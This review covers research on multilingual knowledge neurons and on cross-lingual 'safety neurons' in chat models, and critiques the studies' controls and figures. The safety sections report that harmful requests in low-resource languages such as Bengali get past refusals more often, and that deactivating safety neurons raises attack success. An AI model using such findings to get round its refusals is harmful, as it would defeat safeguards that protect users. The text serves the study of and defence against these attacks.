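The 2023 study used one prompt per fact, although models often answer differently when a question is reworded. In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by collecting more than 170,000 prompts for 7,849 facts in English, French, Chinese, Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. They studied m-BERT, m-GPT, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

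Their method replaces the strict intersection with a score that is higher for neurons with consistent attributions. They average a neuron's attribution over different wordings of the question and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation. After rescaling the results, they do the same across languages. For example, if the multiple is 1 in both steps, a neuron that scores 0.6 in each of four languages gets 0.6, while one that scores 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2 gets 0.2.

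As printed, the rescaling formula subtracts a neuron's lowest score in any language and divides by the range, so every neuron scores 0 in one language and 1 in another. This is puzzling, because a neuron that is strong in every language would then look no more consistent than one that matters only in some.

To replace a fact, Cao and colleagues edited the selected neurons' weights by subtracting the vector for the old English answer and adding the vector for the new one. They then asked about the fact in all seven languages. These are the shares of edited facts that LLaMA 3 answered with the new answer, in per cent:

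| Neurons edited | English | French | Chinese | Finnish | Hungarian | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 82.3 | 65.6 | 61.5 | 74.2 | 63.9 | 72.5 | 82.2 |
| 2023 intersection method | 50.4 | 59.2 | 55.8 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Random | 61.4 | 59.6 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 33.6 | 40.8 | 33.2 |

With the new method, an English edit carried over to the other six languages about 70% of the time. Edits to random neurons carried over 44% of the time, which is high for neurons with no known connection to the fact. In all four models, editing random neurons even worked better than the 2023 method when both the edit and the question were in English.

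After the edits, LLaMA 3 also kept its old answer to only about 12% of unrelated questions with the new method and 8% with random neurons. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the large number of neurons they had to edit. The way they edited the neurons probably contributed too, because adding the vector for "England" to a neuron's outgoing weights makes the model more likely to say "England" whenever that neuron fires. An edit like this could appear to spread across languages only because the model now gives the new answer to almost everything.

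Cao and colleagues count Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean as low-resource languages. Doubling the activations of a fact's neurons corrected up to 45% of LLaMA 3's wrong Finnish answers for one type of fact, compared with 28% for the 2023 method. This shows that the model already had some of the knowledge, but the technique can't answer new questions because finding the neurons requires the correct answer.

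In the second experiment, they trained only the selected neurons on facts the model had got wrong. LLaMA 3 then answered 59% of these facts correctly in Finnish, compared with 40% after training the whole model. But it also began to give wrong answers for nearly half of the Finnish facts it had previously got right.

### Whether a fact's location predicts where to edit

If neurons store facts, editing the neurons that hold a fact should work better than editing others. *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) helps check this by comparing several choices of neurons under the same editing method.

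The researchers select neurons by firing frequency rather than by attribution. For each fact, another model writes 30 paraphrases of the question, and the neurons that fire often on them in every language form the shared set. The researchers then calculate what to add to these neurons' activations so that the model gives the new answer. They store the additions in a separate table and apply them whenever a question contains the subject's name.

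In Llama-3.1-8B, this produced exactly the new answer to 98.9% of the edited questions in English and 84.0% in Chinese. Editing both languages together worked slightly better than editing either alone. By contrast, the average English score of ROME, an older method that edits a single layer, fell by 11 points when it was applied to both languages.

These results don't measure how far an English edit spreads to other languages, because the researchers supplied the new answer and the subject's name in every language. The edits didn't spread far within a language. In both languages, the model gave exactly the right answer to less than 4% of the questions that required reasoning from the new fact.

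The exact choice of neurons made almost no difference. This table shows Llama's overall score on the English and Chinese test. The score averages four kinds of measure, one of which is always 100 because questions about other subjects don't trigger the edit, so every method scores at least 25.

| What was edited | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons in layers 11, 12, 13 and 31 | 74.91 |
| Same number of random neurons in those layers | 74.69 |
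| All neurons in those layers | 74.85 |
| Shared neurons in layer 12 only | 73.35 |
| Shared neurons in layer 0 only | 66.60 |
| Shared neurons in layer 31 only | 33.43 |

The random control is weak because the shared set contains about 68% of the neurons in each edited layer, so a random set of the same size would include about 68% of the shared neurons. With a stricter threshold that kept only 5% of neurons, the score was still 70.25. A random control of that size would have been more informative, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

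The choice of layer mattered much more. The shared neurons were most numerous around layer 12 and in layer 31, the last layer. Editing worked best in layer 12 and almost completely failed in layer 31, where 25 of the 33 points were automatic. Chen and colleagues also found that language-independent knowledge neurons were concentrated in the last one or two layers, and Cao and colleagues found them in the last few. Locating a fact therefore does not reliably show where an edit will work.

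One explanation is that late neurons get high attributions because they affect the answer's wording most directly, but the wording differs between languages. Zhang and colleagues explain their own result similarly, suggesting that a single change so close to the output can't produce the right answer in every language.

### Independent, shared and transferred facts

In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) compared a model's neurons with the text that it had learned from. They distinguish three cases:

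- An independent fact uses different neurons in each language.
- A shared fact uses similar neurons in two languages and appears in the training text of both.
- A transferred fact is one that the model gets right in a language whose training text doesn't contain it.

Most of the analysis concerns m-BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia. It completed 19.1% of the test facts correctly in English, 12.1% in Afrikaans and 1.3% in Japanese. Across the 53 languages, accuracy was only moderately correlated (about 0.5) with the amount of Wikipedia text. Accuracy in Japanese was low mainly because most of the Japanese answers consist of several tokens. On one-token answers it was 15.3%, the same as for Italian.

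For each fact, the researchers took the 50 neurons in each language whose activations differed most from their average over other facts of the same type. The average Jaccard similarity between two languages was 0.24, which means they shared about 19 of the 50 neurons. Some languages could share neurons for a fact while others represented it independently. For a prompt about where William Pitt the Younger had worked, English and German had similar patterns of activity, as did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each other.

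They then searched each language's Wikipedia for passages that mention both the subject and the answer. The model often got facts right in languages whose Wikipedia had no such passage, but many of these facts could be guessed. For example, the name "Sega Sports R&D" suggests that Sega owns it, and Go Hyeon-jeong's name suggests that her native language is Korean. Removing such facts left only a fraction, including the fact that NBC originally broadcast *Crime & Punishment*. These are better candidates for transfer, and some appear in languages including Albanian, Slovenian and Galician.

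Even the remaining cases are uncertain, because the search required exact matches. Albanian and Slovenian change the endings of names, so some facts counted as absent may have appeared in the text in another form.

A model can answer correctly in two languages because it learned the fact from separate documents or made a lucky guess. Similar internal vectors don't prove shared storage either. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that were each trained on a single language and share no weights. The study fitted a rotation that maps the English model's vectors onto those of another model, then used it to insert an English concept into that model's computation. In a test on capitals, this moved the prediction towards the inserted country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for a vector from the model's own language and about 50% for a random one. Two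 models can evidently represent a country in much the same way while storing everything about it separately.

### Removing a fact in one language and testing it in another

A more direct test is to find a fact's neurons in English, switch them off and check whether the model can still produce the fact in another language. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) ran this test in *Alignment without Transfer* on models with 1 billion weights that they had trained on English and either German, French, Arabic or Chinese.

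They used integrated gradients to find the top 100 feed-forward neurons for each fact in each language. To avoid counting facts that look identical in both languages, they left out answers such as "Paris". Their measure of sharing is the causal ablation transfer rate:

$$\mathrm{CTR} = \frac{d_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}}$$

For a question in Arabic, $d_{\text{own}}$ is the damage from removing the neurons found in Arabic, and $d_{\text{cross}}$ is the damage from removing those found in English. Each $b$ is the damage from removing the neurons of a different fact. If removing the Arabic neurons causes 9 units of damage and removing the English ones causes 6, and the corresponding values of $b$ are 5 and 4 respectively, the rate is (6 − 4)/(9 − 5), or 0.5.

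Removing 100 random neurons lowered the logarithm of the answer's probability by less than 0.02, but removing the neurons of a different fact lowered it by 3 to 7. A drop of 3 makes an answer about 20 times less likely. Much of what "knowledge neurons" do is therefore not specific to their fact, and removing only random neurons as a control would not have shown this.

After this correction, some sharing remained in every pair of languages, and it was consistently higher for German and French than for Arabic and Chinese. Sharing also depended on how many languages the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens covered. With 419 languages, the rate was 0.51 for German, 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With only the two languages in the model, the rates rose to 0.61, 0.56 and 0.33. Chinese showed little systematic improvement.

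A better vocabulary also makes a better model, and that improvement alone might increase sharing. When the researchers compared checkpoints of equal quality, about half to two thirds of the gain remained. Low-resource languages usually get a small part of the vocabulary, which may be one reason they share less. However, all five languages in the experiment have plenty of text.

More sharing did not make English data more useful. When the amount of text in the other language stayed the same, adding English slightly improved predictions of French text, made little difference for German, and worsened predictions for Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokenizer the model used. But this measure covers all kinds of text, so it could miss an improvement in factual recall.

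### Teaching a model invented facts

Real facts appear in an unknown number of documents in each language, which makes transfer hard to measure. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. During pre-training, they showed the model each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in many different wordings. They then tested it with multiple-choice questions and fitted the equation

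$$\mathrm{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

$N_A$ and $N_B$ are the number of times the fact occurred in training in languages A and B, and $\mathrm{acc}_A$ is the model's accuracy in A. The ratio $\beta_B / \beta_A$ compares the value of training on the fact in B with the value of training on it in A, the language of the question.

For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged over both directions was 0.9% in a model with 360 million weights. At that rate, the model would need about 110 exposures to a fact in one language to learn as much as from one exposure in the other. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 7 billion weights.

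Grammar and script can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened with two copies of English. Gaber and colleagues gave every token a twin with a different number and wrote half of the training text in twins. The two "languages" differed only in their token numbers, yet the ratio was −2.6%, zero within the margin of error. Sharing half of each pair's initial vector raised the ratio to 82.7%.

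This suggested a remedy for real languages. The researchers replaced each Arabic word with its English dictionary translation but kept the Arabic word order, so that the two languages used the same tokens. The ratio rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters had no effect (−0.3%), so the shared tokens have to mean the same thing in both languages. The ratio was 17.9% from Arabic to English but only 7.3% from English to Arabic, the direction that most speakers of low-resource languages need.

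By this account, the Swahili sentence about Dodoma may have an advantage over the Chinese one, because the names of the country and its capital are spelled the same in Swahili and English. This is an inference, since Arabic and Russian don't use the Latin alphabet and Gaber and colleagues tested no pair of languages that both use it.

The ablation study and the study by von Rad and colleagues measure different things, which is why the ablation ratios seem hard to reconcile with the transfer rates of 0.10 to 0.33 that von Rad and colleagues found for Arabic. The ablation study covers only facts that the model already knew in both languages and had probably read in both. A model can learn a fact separately from English and Arabic documents and still use some of the same neurons for it.

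The results also differ on whether sharing develops during pre-training. The 1-billion-weight models generally came to represent translations of the same sentence more similarly as training went on, especially for Arabic and Chinese. In the twin-English experiment, even tokens that started with identical vectors became less alike, and the ratio ended at 78.6%. Gaber and colleagues cite an observational study of training checkpoints by Liu and colleagues (2025), which found that whether the model knew a fact in a language depended mainly on how often the fact appeared in that language. All of these models are small by current standards, and the improvement from 0.9% to 5.9% does not establish how much sharing occurs in larger ones.

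### Facts that a model knows in English but not in another language

A model that answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Chinese may lack the fact in Chinese, or it may have the fact and fail to use it. *Lost in Multilinguality* gives an example of the second. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA-2 had "Ottawa" as its leading candidate in the middle layers but answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

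The study examined 2,619 facts, in 12 languages for LLaMA-2 and seven for a small BLOOM model. It focused on facts that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. In these cases, the correct answer usually rose in rank through the middle layers, much as it did when the model answered correctly. The study concludes that errors arise mainly in the late step that converts the answer into the target language. A shortcut around the last layers improved both accuracy and consistency between languages.

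Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, reached a different conclusion about Llama-3.2-3B. They tested 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and the model answered only 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never became the top prediction.

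The two studies may disagree because they counted different errors. Lu and colleagues included every wrong answer, so some of their retrieval failures may involve facts that the model didn't know in English either. The other study excluded such facts, which would make conversion look more important. Both studies also rely on the logit lens and share its limitations.

Lu and colleagues found that conversion often fails even when the model can translate the word. When asked to translate the answers, the model got 56.1% right. Translation and recall used the same late layers, but their patterns of neuron activity had an average similarity of only 0.5. The researchers therefore took the average difference between the model's activations on translation prompts and on factual prompts, and added it at layer 21. In cases where the model had the correct English answer midway, this raised the share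 of correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%. Chinese, Japanese and Korean gained the most.

Retrieval seems to go wrong earlier. When a prompt asks for Thailand's main religion, the model normally carries the idea of "religion" to the last token before it looks up "Buddhism". At layer 16, this idea was the leading candidate for 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Adding five worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap, so Lu and colleagues derived a second vector from such examples. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19.0 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

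The same two vectors were used for every fact and language, so they can't have supplied the answers, and at least some of the missing facts must already have been in the model. Part of the gain may come from answer format, because worked examples also show what form an answer should take, and a model that stores the right answer but starts its reply with another word would be marked wrong.

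## Safety neurons shared with English

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests using mostly English examples, and the refusals carry over unevenly to other languages. On AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful test requests, the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 fulfilled 5.6% of requests in English, 30.4% in Korean and 72.9% in Bengali.

*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang et al., ICML 2026) proposes that a model refuses in Bengali largely with neurons it also uses to refuse in English, and that it refuses less often in languages that share fewer of these neurons. When Zhang and colleagues trained the English safety neurons on translated refusals, attacks succeeded far less often in all three models they tested. In two of the models, however, training random neurons on the same refusals achieved most of the improvement.

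### Contrasting harmful and ordinary requests

The neurons in this study are rows and columns of attention matrices. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the model's output changes without each one, using, in each language, 802 harmful requests followed by refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests followed by normal answers.

Most neurons that matter for a harmful request in Bengali matter for any request in Bengali, because they handle the language's words and grammar. The researchers therefore took the 3% of neurons in each layer that mattered most for harmful requests and removed those that were also in the top 3% for ordinary requests. They call the remaining neurons the language's monolingual safety neurons. Few remain, because the two sets overlapped by more than 90% in every language.

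A language's shared safety neurons are the safety neurons it has in common with English. They differ by language. Thai and Bengali, for example, may share different safety neurons with English.

Harmful and ordinary requests also differ in topic, and refusals use different phrases from normal answers. The contrast could therefore pick out neurons for vocabulary about weapons or for the wording of an apology. All the non-English requests are also translations. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that natural requests would differ in content and length between languages, making the neurons harder to compare.

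They report that attack success is lower in languages with more safety neurons, and they attribute the weakness of lower-resource languages to a scarcity of these neurons. Their overlap figures for Qwen3-8B appear to conflict with this explanation. The two lists should be equally long, since each contains the top 3%, and they overlap by 94.2% in English and 90.8% in Bengali. That leaves 5.8% of the list as safety neurons in English and 9.2% in Bengali, so Bengali should have about 1.6 times as many as English. Either the lists differ in length or the reported counts don't follow from the stated method.

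### Removing the neurons shared with English

To test whether the models need these neurons, Zhang and colleagues deactivated them and measured attack success in seven languages: English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. Deactivating each language's full set raised attack success against Qwen3-8B on AdvBench-x by 25.9 points on average. Deactivating only the shared neurons raised it by 9.5 points in the six languages other than English. Deactivating the same number of random neurons changed it by less than half a point in both cases.

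Attack success can rise only if the model still writes usable answers, so a rise is more specific evidence than the collapses in accuracy after removing all-shared or keystone neurons. General damage to the model could explain those collapses.

Removing the shared neurons had a smaller effect than removing the full sets, although the paper calls the two effects "comparable". In Qwen3, attack success rose by an average of 9.5 points without the shared neurons and 25.9 points without the full sets, but only the second average includes English. The starting averages imply that Qwen3 originally fulfilled about 0.4% of the English requests. Even if it fulfilled all of them without its English safety neurons, removing the full sets must have raised attack success in the other six languages by an average of at least 13.6 points. The shared neurons thus account for at most 70% of the full effect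 in those languages. In Llama 3.1, where the rises were 6.3 points without the shared neurons and 36.8 without the full sets, the same calculation gives at most 23%.

Removing a smaller set of neurons might do less damage even if each neuron in it matters more. Zhang and colleagues believe this is the case, and suggest that a language's unshared safety neurons handle only superficial features of the language. Testing this idea would have required removing the unshared neurons alone, which they did not do.

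Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, made that comparison in Qwen3-VL, a related model that accepts both images and text. They considered only feed-forward neurons that responded to harm in both images and text. The model originally fulfilled 19.6% of requests in which the harm was mainly in the text. This rose to 51.0% without the neurons that other languages share with English, but only to 26.4% without the unshared ones. Scores on mathematics and on college-level questions about images changed by about one point or less.

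This supports the view that a model's refusals depend most on the shared neurons. But Shi and colleagues don't say whether the two groups were the same size. Requiring a neuron to be listed in two languages also favours influential neurons, as in other studies of sharing.

### Estimates of overlap

An earlier paper, *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about sharing. It looked for safety neurons, meaning neurons that mattered for every harmful request in a collection, in three chat models and compared them across English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Two languages typically shared less than 30% of their safety neurons, and the researchers inferred that safety doesn't transfer between languages.

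The overlap doesn't support this inference. The safety neurons made up less than 1% of each model. Two random sets that each contain 0.5% of a model's neurons would share about 0.5% of their members, so even a 10% overlap would be 20 times the amount expected by chance. A small group of shared neurons could also have a disproportionate effect on safety.

Shi, Shen and several of the same co-authors found more overlap in an earlier study of Qwen3-VL, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (first posted in April 2026). They report that French, Spanish and German share about 55% to 60% of their safety neurons, while Chinese shares about 30% to 40% with European languages. The overlap was greater for harm in text than in images.

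The studies also disagree about where safety neurons are. Zhao and colleagues found most of them in attention, including 77% in LLaMA-2's chat model, and concluded that the early layers handle safety. The April study examined only feed-forward neurons and found the most safety neurons in layers 20 to 30 of Qwen3-VL. The two groups tested different models with different criteria, so their percentages can't be used to determine how many safety neurons languages share.

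Some evidence for sharing between languages doesn't depend on choosing neurons. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied refusal as a single direction in a model's activations. Across 14 languages, a direction derived from English prompts also affected whether models refused in other languages. Languages can share a direction even if each uses a somewhat different set of neurons to produce it.

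### Training the English set on translated refusals

Zhao and colleagues had already shown that training only a model's safety neurons can be enough to defend it against attacks. Using 50 examples of refusals, they cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack on a Llama 3 chat model from 65.5% to 2.0%.

Zhang and colleagues adapted this idea to several languages:

1. They took the 802 harmful English requests and refusals that they had used to find the neurons.
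2. They translated them into the other languages.
3. They trained the model on the English and translated versions together, changing only its English safety neurons.

Every language's shared neurons are by definition part of the English set, so the researchers expected that training the whole set would lead the other languages to use more of it. The number of shared neurons in Llama 3.1 did rise after training, but this is less informative than it seems because the model had just learned to give matching refusals to translations of the same requests.

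The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over all seven languages. The last three columns use the multilingual data, and the "English data" column shows a test with refusals in English only.

| Model and test | Original | English data | Random neurons | Whole model | English safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, AdvBench-x | 7.8 | 42.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2, MultiJail | 10.9 | 23.5 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
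| Qwen3, AdvBench-x | 15.6 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3, MultiJail | 19.9 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1, AdvBench-x | 30.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1, MultiJail | 31.5 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

Training the English safety neurons gave the lowest attack success in all six rows, though it was usually only slightly lower than with training the whole model. The method also beat MPO, an existing method for multilingual safety, on MultiJail, a second collection of harmful requests in many languages. Across English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali, attack success against Llama 3.1 was 3.4% with safety-neuron training and 5.1% with MPO. Against Gemma 2, the rates were 2.8% and 7.2%.

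Some of the other comparisons are unreliable. The paper gives the same two scores for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 after training with LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to a model's weight matrices. At least one pair was presumably copied by mistake. The scores for two other defences also repeat across tests or models.

The more important control trained random neurons. On AdvBench-x, this achieved 83% of the full reduction in Llama 3.1 and 85% in Gemma 2. On MultiJail, it achieved a little over 60% in both. Most of the benefit in these two models therefore came from the translated refusals, not the choice of neurons. In Qwen3, random neurons achieved 42% of the reduction on AdvBench-x and only 4% on MultiJail, so the choice of neurons mattered a great deal.

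Even in Qwen3, it isn't clear that the chosen neurons worked better because they encode safety. They come from the 3% of attention neurons with the greatest effect on the output, whereas most random neurons have little effect. The same amount of training usually changes a model's behaviour more when it acts on influential neurons. A fairer control would train neurons that are just as influential but matter mainly for ordinary requests. To test whether sharing matters, the researchers could have trained English safety neurons that no other language shares.

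The researchers may have trained the whole list of important neurons, most of which are not safety neurons by their own definition. They report changing 0.51% of Llama 3.1's weights. Its attention matrices contain about 17% of the weights, so the top 3% of their rows and columns would be about 0.5% of the model, which nearly matches the reported share. Only about a twentieth of that should remain after removing the neurons that matter for ordinary requests. The numbers for Gemma 2 and Qwen3 fit the same pattern.

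### English refusals and languages left out of training

Training on Bengali refusals can make a model safer in Bengali even if the two languages, Bengali and English, share no safety neurons. Testing whether English safety data also helps Bengali speakers therefore requires training data that contain no Bengali.

Training on English refusals alone affected the three models very differently. It cut attack success against Llama 3.1 on AdvBench-x from 30.2% to 7.2%, barely helped Qwen3, and raised attack success against Gemma 2 from 7.8% to 42.9%. The 42.9% average includes English, in which Gemma 2 probably refused nearly every request after this training. If so, it fulfilled about half of the requests in the other languages.

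Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety learned from English data can stay confined to English. This explains why safety in other languages might not improve, but not why Gemma 2 became so much worse. The training may have disrupted the model's existing refusals in other languages, which would mean that shared neurons can also spread damage.

For a second test, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 on all the languages except one and then tested it on the missing one. These are the results on MultiJail, in per cent:

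| Language left out | Original model | After training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 19.4 | 7.6 |
| Afrikaans | 27.3 | 4.1 |
| Korean | 30.5 | 7.6 |
| Nepali | 55.9 | 14.0 |
| Bengali | 65.7 | 15.2 |

Two of the paper's tables disagree on the original scores for Korean and Bengali. One lists them as 30.47% and 65.71% on MultiJail and 30.38% and 72.88% on AdvBench-x, while the table for this experiment swaps the scores between the two benchmarks. The table above uses the first version because only that version matches the paper's MultiJail average of 35.08% over the six non-English languages. The conclusion is the same with either version.

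Refusals carried over to languages outside the training data, including Nepali and Bengali. Adding Bengali to the training data still lowered attack success, from 15.2% to 6.0% on MultiJail and from 12.8% to 0.6% on AdvBench-x.

The experiment doesn't show that shared safety neurons caused the improvement. The researchers didn't repeat it with random neurons, even though random neurons had worked well in Llama 3.1 when the data covered every language. The model also learned from five other non-English languages, not just English, and examples of refusals in those languages may have taught it to refuse in any language.

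### Harmless requests and English norms

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so any claim of improved safety also needs a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests, especially ones that look dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues don't report such a rate. They include a few sample answers in which Qwen3 explains how Python and C++ manage memory and gives a recipe for a dessert called a "chocolate bomb". The examples are in English, so they don't show whether the model still answers similar requests in Bengali or Nepali.

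The researchers tested general ability in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Japanese. After they trained the English safety neurons, Gemma 2's average on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, rose from 54.7% to 55.5%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 79.0% to 79.4%. Qwen3 gained 1.3 points on MGSM and lost 0.9 on MMLU. Training all of Gemma 2 lowered its MGSM score to 23.9% and its MMLU score to 12.9%.

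These results show that the models tested do not refuse every question, but even a cautious model is unlikely to refuse a mathematics problem. The paper also reports no general-ability results for Llama 3.1, the model with the largest safety gains.

In their impact statement, Zhang and colleagues warn that a method built on English neurons could impose English-centred ideas of safety on other cultures, and call for cultural checks. They justify using translated requests by arguing that their work concerns dangers most cultures recognise, such as building weapons, self-harm and extreme violence. The problem is greater for requests about religion, politics or insults, where a direct translation may be harmless in one place and inflammatory in another. AdvBench-x and MultiJail are translations too, so a low score on them doesn't show that a model recognises harm specific to Bengali speakers.

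### Models that accept images

In their April 2026 study, Shi and colleagues extended the approach to models that accept images and tested for unnecessary refusals. They ranked feed-forward neurons by how much each adds to its layer's output. As in the ICML study, they selected the top 3% in each layer for harmful inputs, then excluded those that ranked as high for ordinary inputs.

The study tested three models in ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. By most standards, none of these languages is short of training text, although the study classes all but Chinese and English as non-high-resource. The harm was mainly in the picture in some test requests and mainly in the words in others.

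The researchers then trained the safety neurons, about 0.03% of each model's weights, on harmful requests and refusals in all ten languages. Attack success in per cent fell as follows:

| Model | Harm in image, before | After | Harm in text, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 23.6 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 20.9 | 6.1 | 22.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30.7 | 6.2 | 19.6 | 5.5 |

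Training random neurons in the same layers of Qwen3-VL worked almost as well, leaving attack success at 7.7% for images and 7.3% for text. This was about 94% of the reduction from training the safety neurons for images and 87% for text. These results contradict Shi and colleagues' claim that the safety neurons are irreplaceable targets for training.

Neuron choice contributed little, which also weakens the evidence from one of their transfer tests. Training neurons found with German or Chinese requests made the model safer in French and Spanish, and German neurons worked better than Chinese ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater similarity among the European languages. But the test didn't include random neurons as a control, and they might have done nearly as well.

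The trained model seldom refused harmless requests. It answered 98% of the requests in XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 100% before training. Its refusal rate on ordinary questions about images rose only from 6.8% to 7.3%.

In July, Shi and colleagues tested transfer from English more directly. For *One Anchor for All*, they used other languages to find the neurons shared with English but trained those neurons on English refusals alone. These are the average rates of attack success over the same ten languages, in per cent, with harm in the image before the slash and harm in the text after it:

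| Model | Original | Random neurons | Whole model | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 30.1 / 29.3 | 17.7 / 14.5 | 8.1 / 6.9 | 4.9 / 5.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 23.6 / 16.2 | 12.4 / 9.0 | 13.5 / 7.1 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30.7 / 19.6 | 19.3 / 12.4 | 17.7 / 9.3 | 10.0 / 6.9 |

English data helped in all three models, unlike in Gemma 2. The improvement extended to Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian, which were not used to choose or train the neurons. In Qwen3-VL, the attack success rate in those languages fell from 35.2% to 13.0% for images and from 21.3% to 8.5% for text.

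The choice of neurons also mattered more than in the April study, with random neurons achieving only about half to two thirds of the reduction. This is what one would expect if shared neurons help mainly with transfer. Almost any neurons can learn refusals when the data contain them in every language, but when the data are only in English, it helps to change the neurons that other languages also use. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the studies differ in other ways, including the amount of data, the number of training rounds and how they chose neurons.

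Comparing the two studies also shows that training data in each language helps. In Qwen3-VL, attacks with image requests succeeded 7.7% of the time when random neurons were trained on ten languages, and 10.0% of the time when shared neurons were trained on English. For text requests, the two methods were about equal.

The July method made one model, Gemma 3, refuse more harmless questions about images. It refused 4 of 218 before training and 20 after. Shi and colleagues write that unnecessary refusals don't increase significantly, which is true of Qwen3-VL, where the count went from 15 to 14, but hard to accept for Gemma 3. Training the whole model raised Gemma 3's count almost as much, to 19.

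There is very little evidence from low-resource languages. The researchers ran part of MultiJail on Qwen3-VL in Bengali and Javanese. Before training, the model fulfilled 0.3% of the harmful requests in Bengali, compared with 5.1% in English, so there was almost nothing to improve. In Javanese, the rate fell from 5.7% to 4.8% after training, a difference of about three requests out of 315.

### A set common to six languages

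*Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shares two authors with the earlier *Who Transfers Safety?* but gives English no special role. It identifies safety neurons separately in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali and keeps only those common to all six, a set called the safety kernel. A neuron here is one entry of the vector that a feed-forward weight matrix produces.

The score is higher for neurons that are more active on harmful prompts than on safe ones. It increases with the difference in average activation and with the size of that difference relative to the neuron's usual variation. For example, a neuron that averages 30 on harmful prompts and 26 on safe ones has a larger difference than one that averages 3 and 1. But if the first typically varies by 8 and the second by 0.5, the second distinguishes the two kinds of prompt far more reliably.

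The researchers kept the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons in each of six languages. About 1,050 neurons were on all six lists in Qwen3-8B and about 1,350 in Llama 3.1. Six random lists of this length would almost certainly have no neuron in common. When the researchers left out one language at a time, the shared set grew by only 8.3% on average and by at most 17.6%, when they left out Bengali. If noise in the lists mostly determined which neurons were shared, the set should have grown much more.

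In the causal test in *Safety Kernel*, removing the kernel weakened refusals 87% as much as removing each language's full set in Qwen3, and 90% as much in Llama 3.1. These effects are close enough to call comparable. Removing random neurons had little effect. The contrast with the ICML study may come from how the two studies define neurons or how they select them, but *Safety Kernel* doesn't resolve this.

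Xie and colleagues also used the kernel to make models safer without training. They recorded its average activations while a model was refusing requests in English and Chinese, then added those values to the same neurons while the model answered in other languages. Average attack success in those languages fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen3, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama 3.1 and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma 2. The safety effect of the English and Chinese activations therefore transfers to other languages, though it was modest in Llama 3.1. Adding these activations could also make a model refuse harmless requests, and the researchers do not report how often that happens, either with this method or after training.

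The training experiment used refusals in several languages and restricted LoRA's changes to the kernel. The comparisons were unrestricted LoRA and LoRA restricted to either an English set of the same size as the kernel or the union of all six languages' sets. The table shows attack success on MultiJail and accuracy on MGSM, both in per cent.

| What the training changed | Qwen3, attack success | Qwen3, mathematics | Llama 3.1, attack success | Llama 3.1, mathematics |
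|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.4 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 47.0 |
| All feed-forward outputs | 5.5 | 44.4 | 4.7 | 38.1 |
| English safety neurons | 8.3 | 45.0 | 6.8 | 43.9 |
| Union of six languages | 6.4 | 58.5 | 4.9 | 46.2 |
| Safety kernel | 7.5 | 58.0 | 5.3 | 46.1 |

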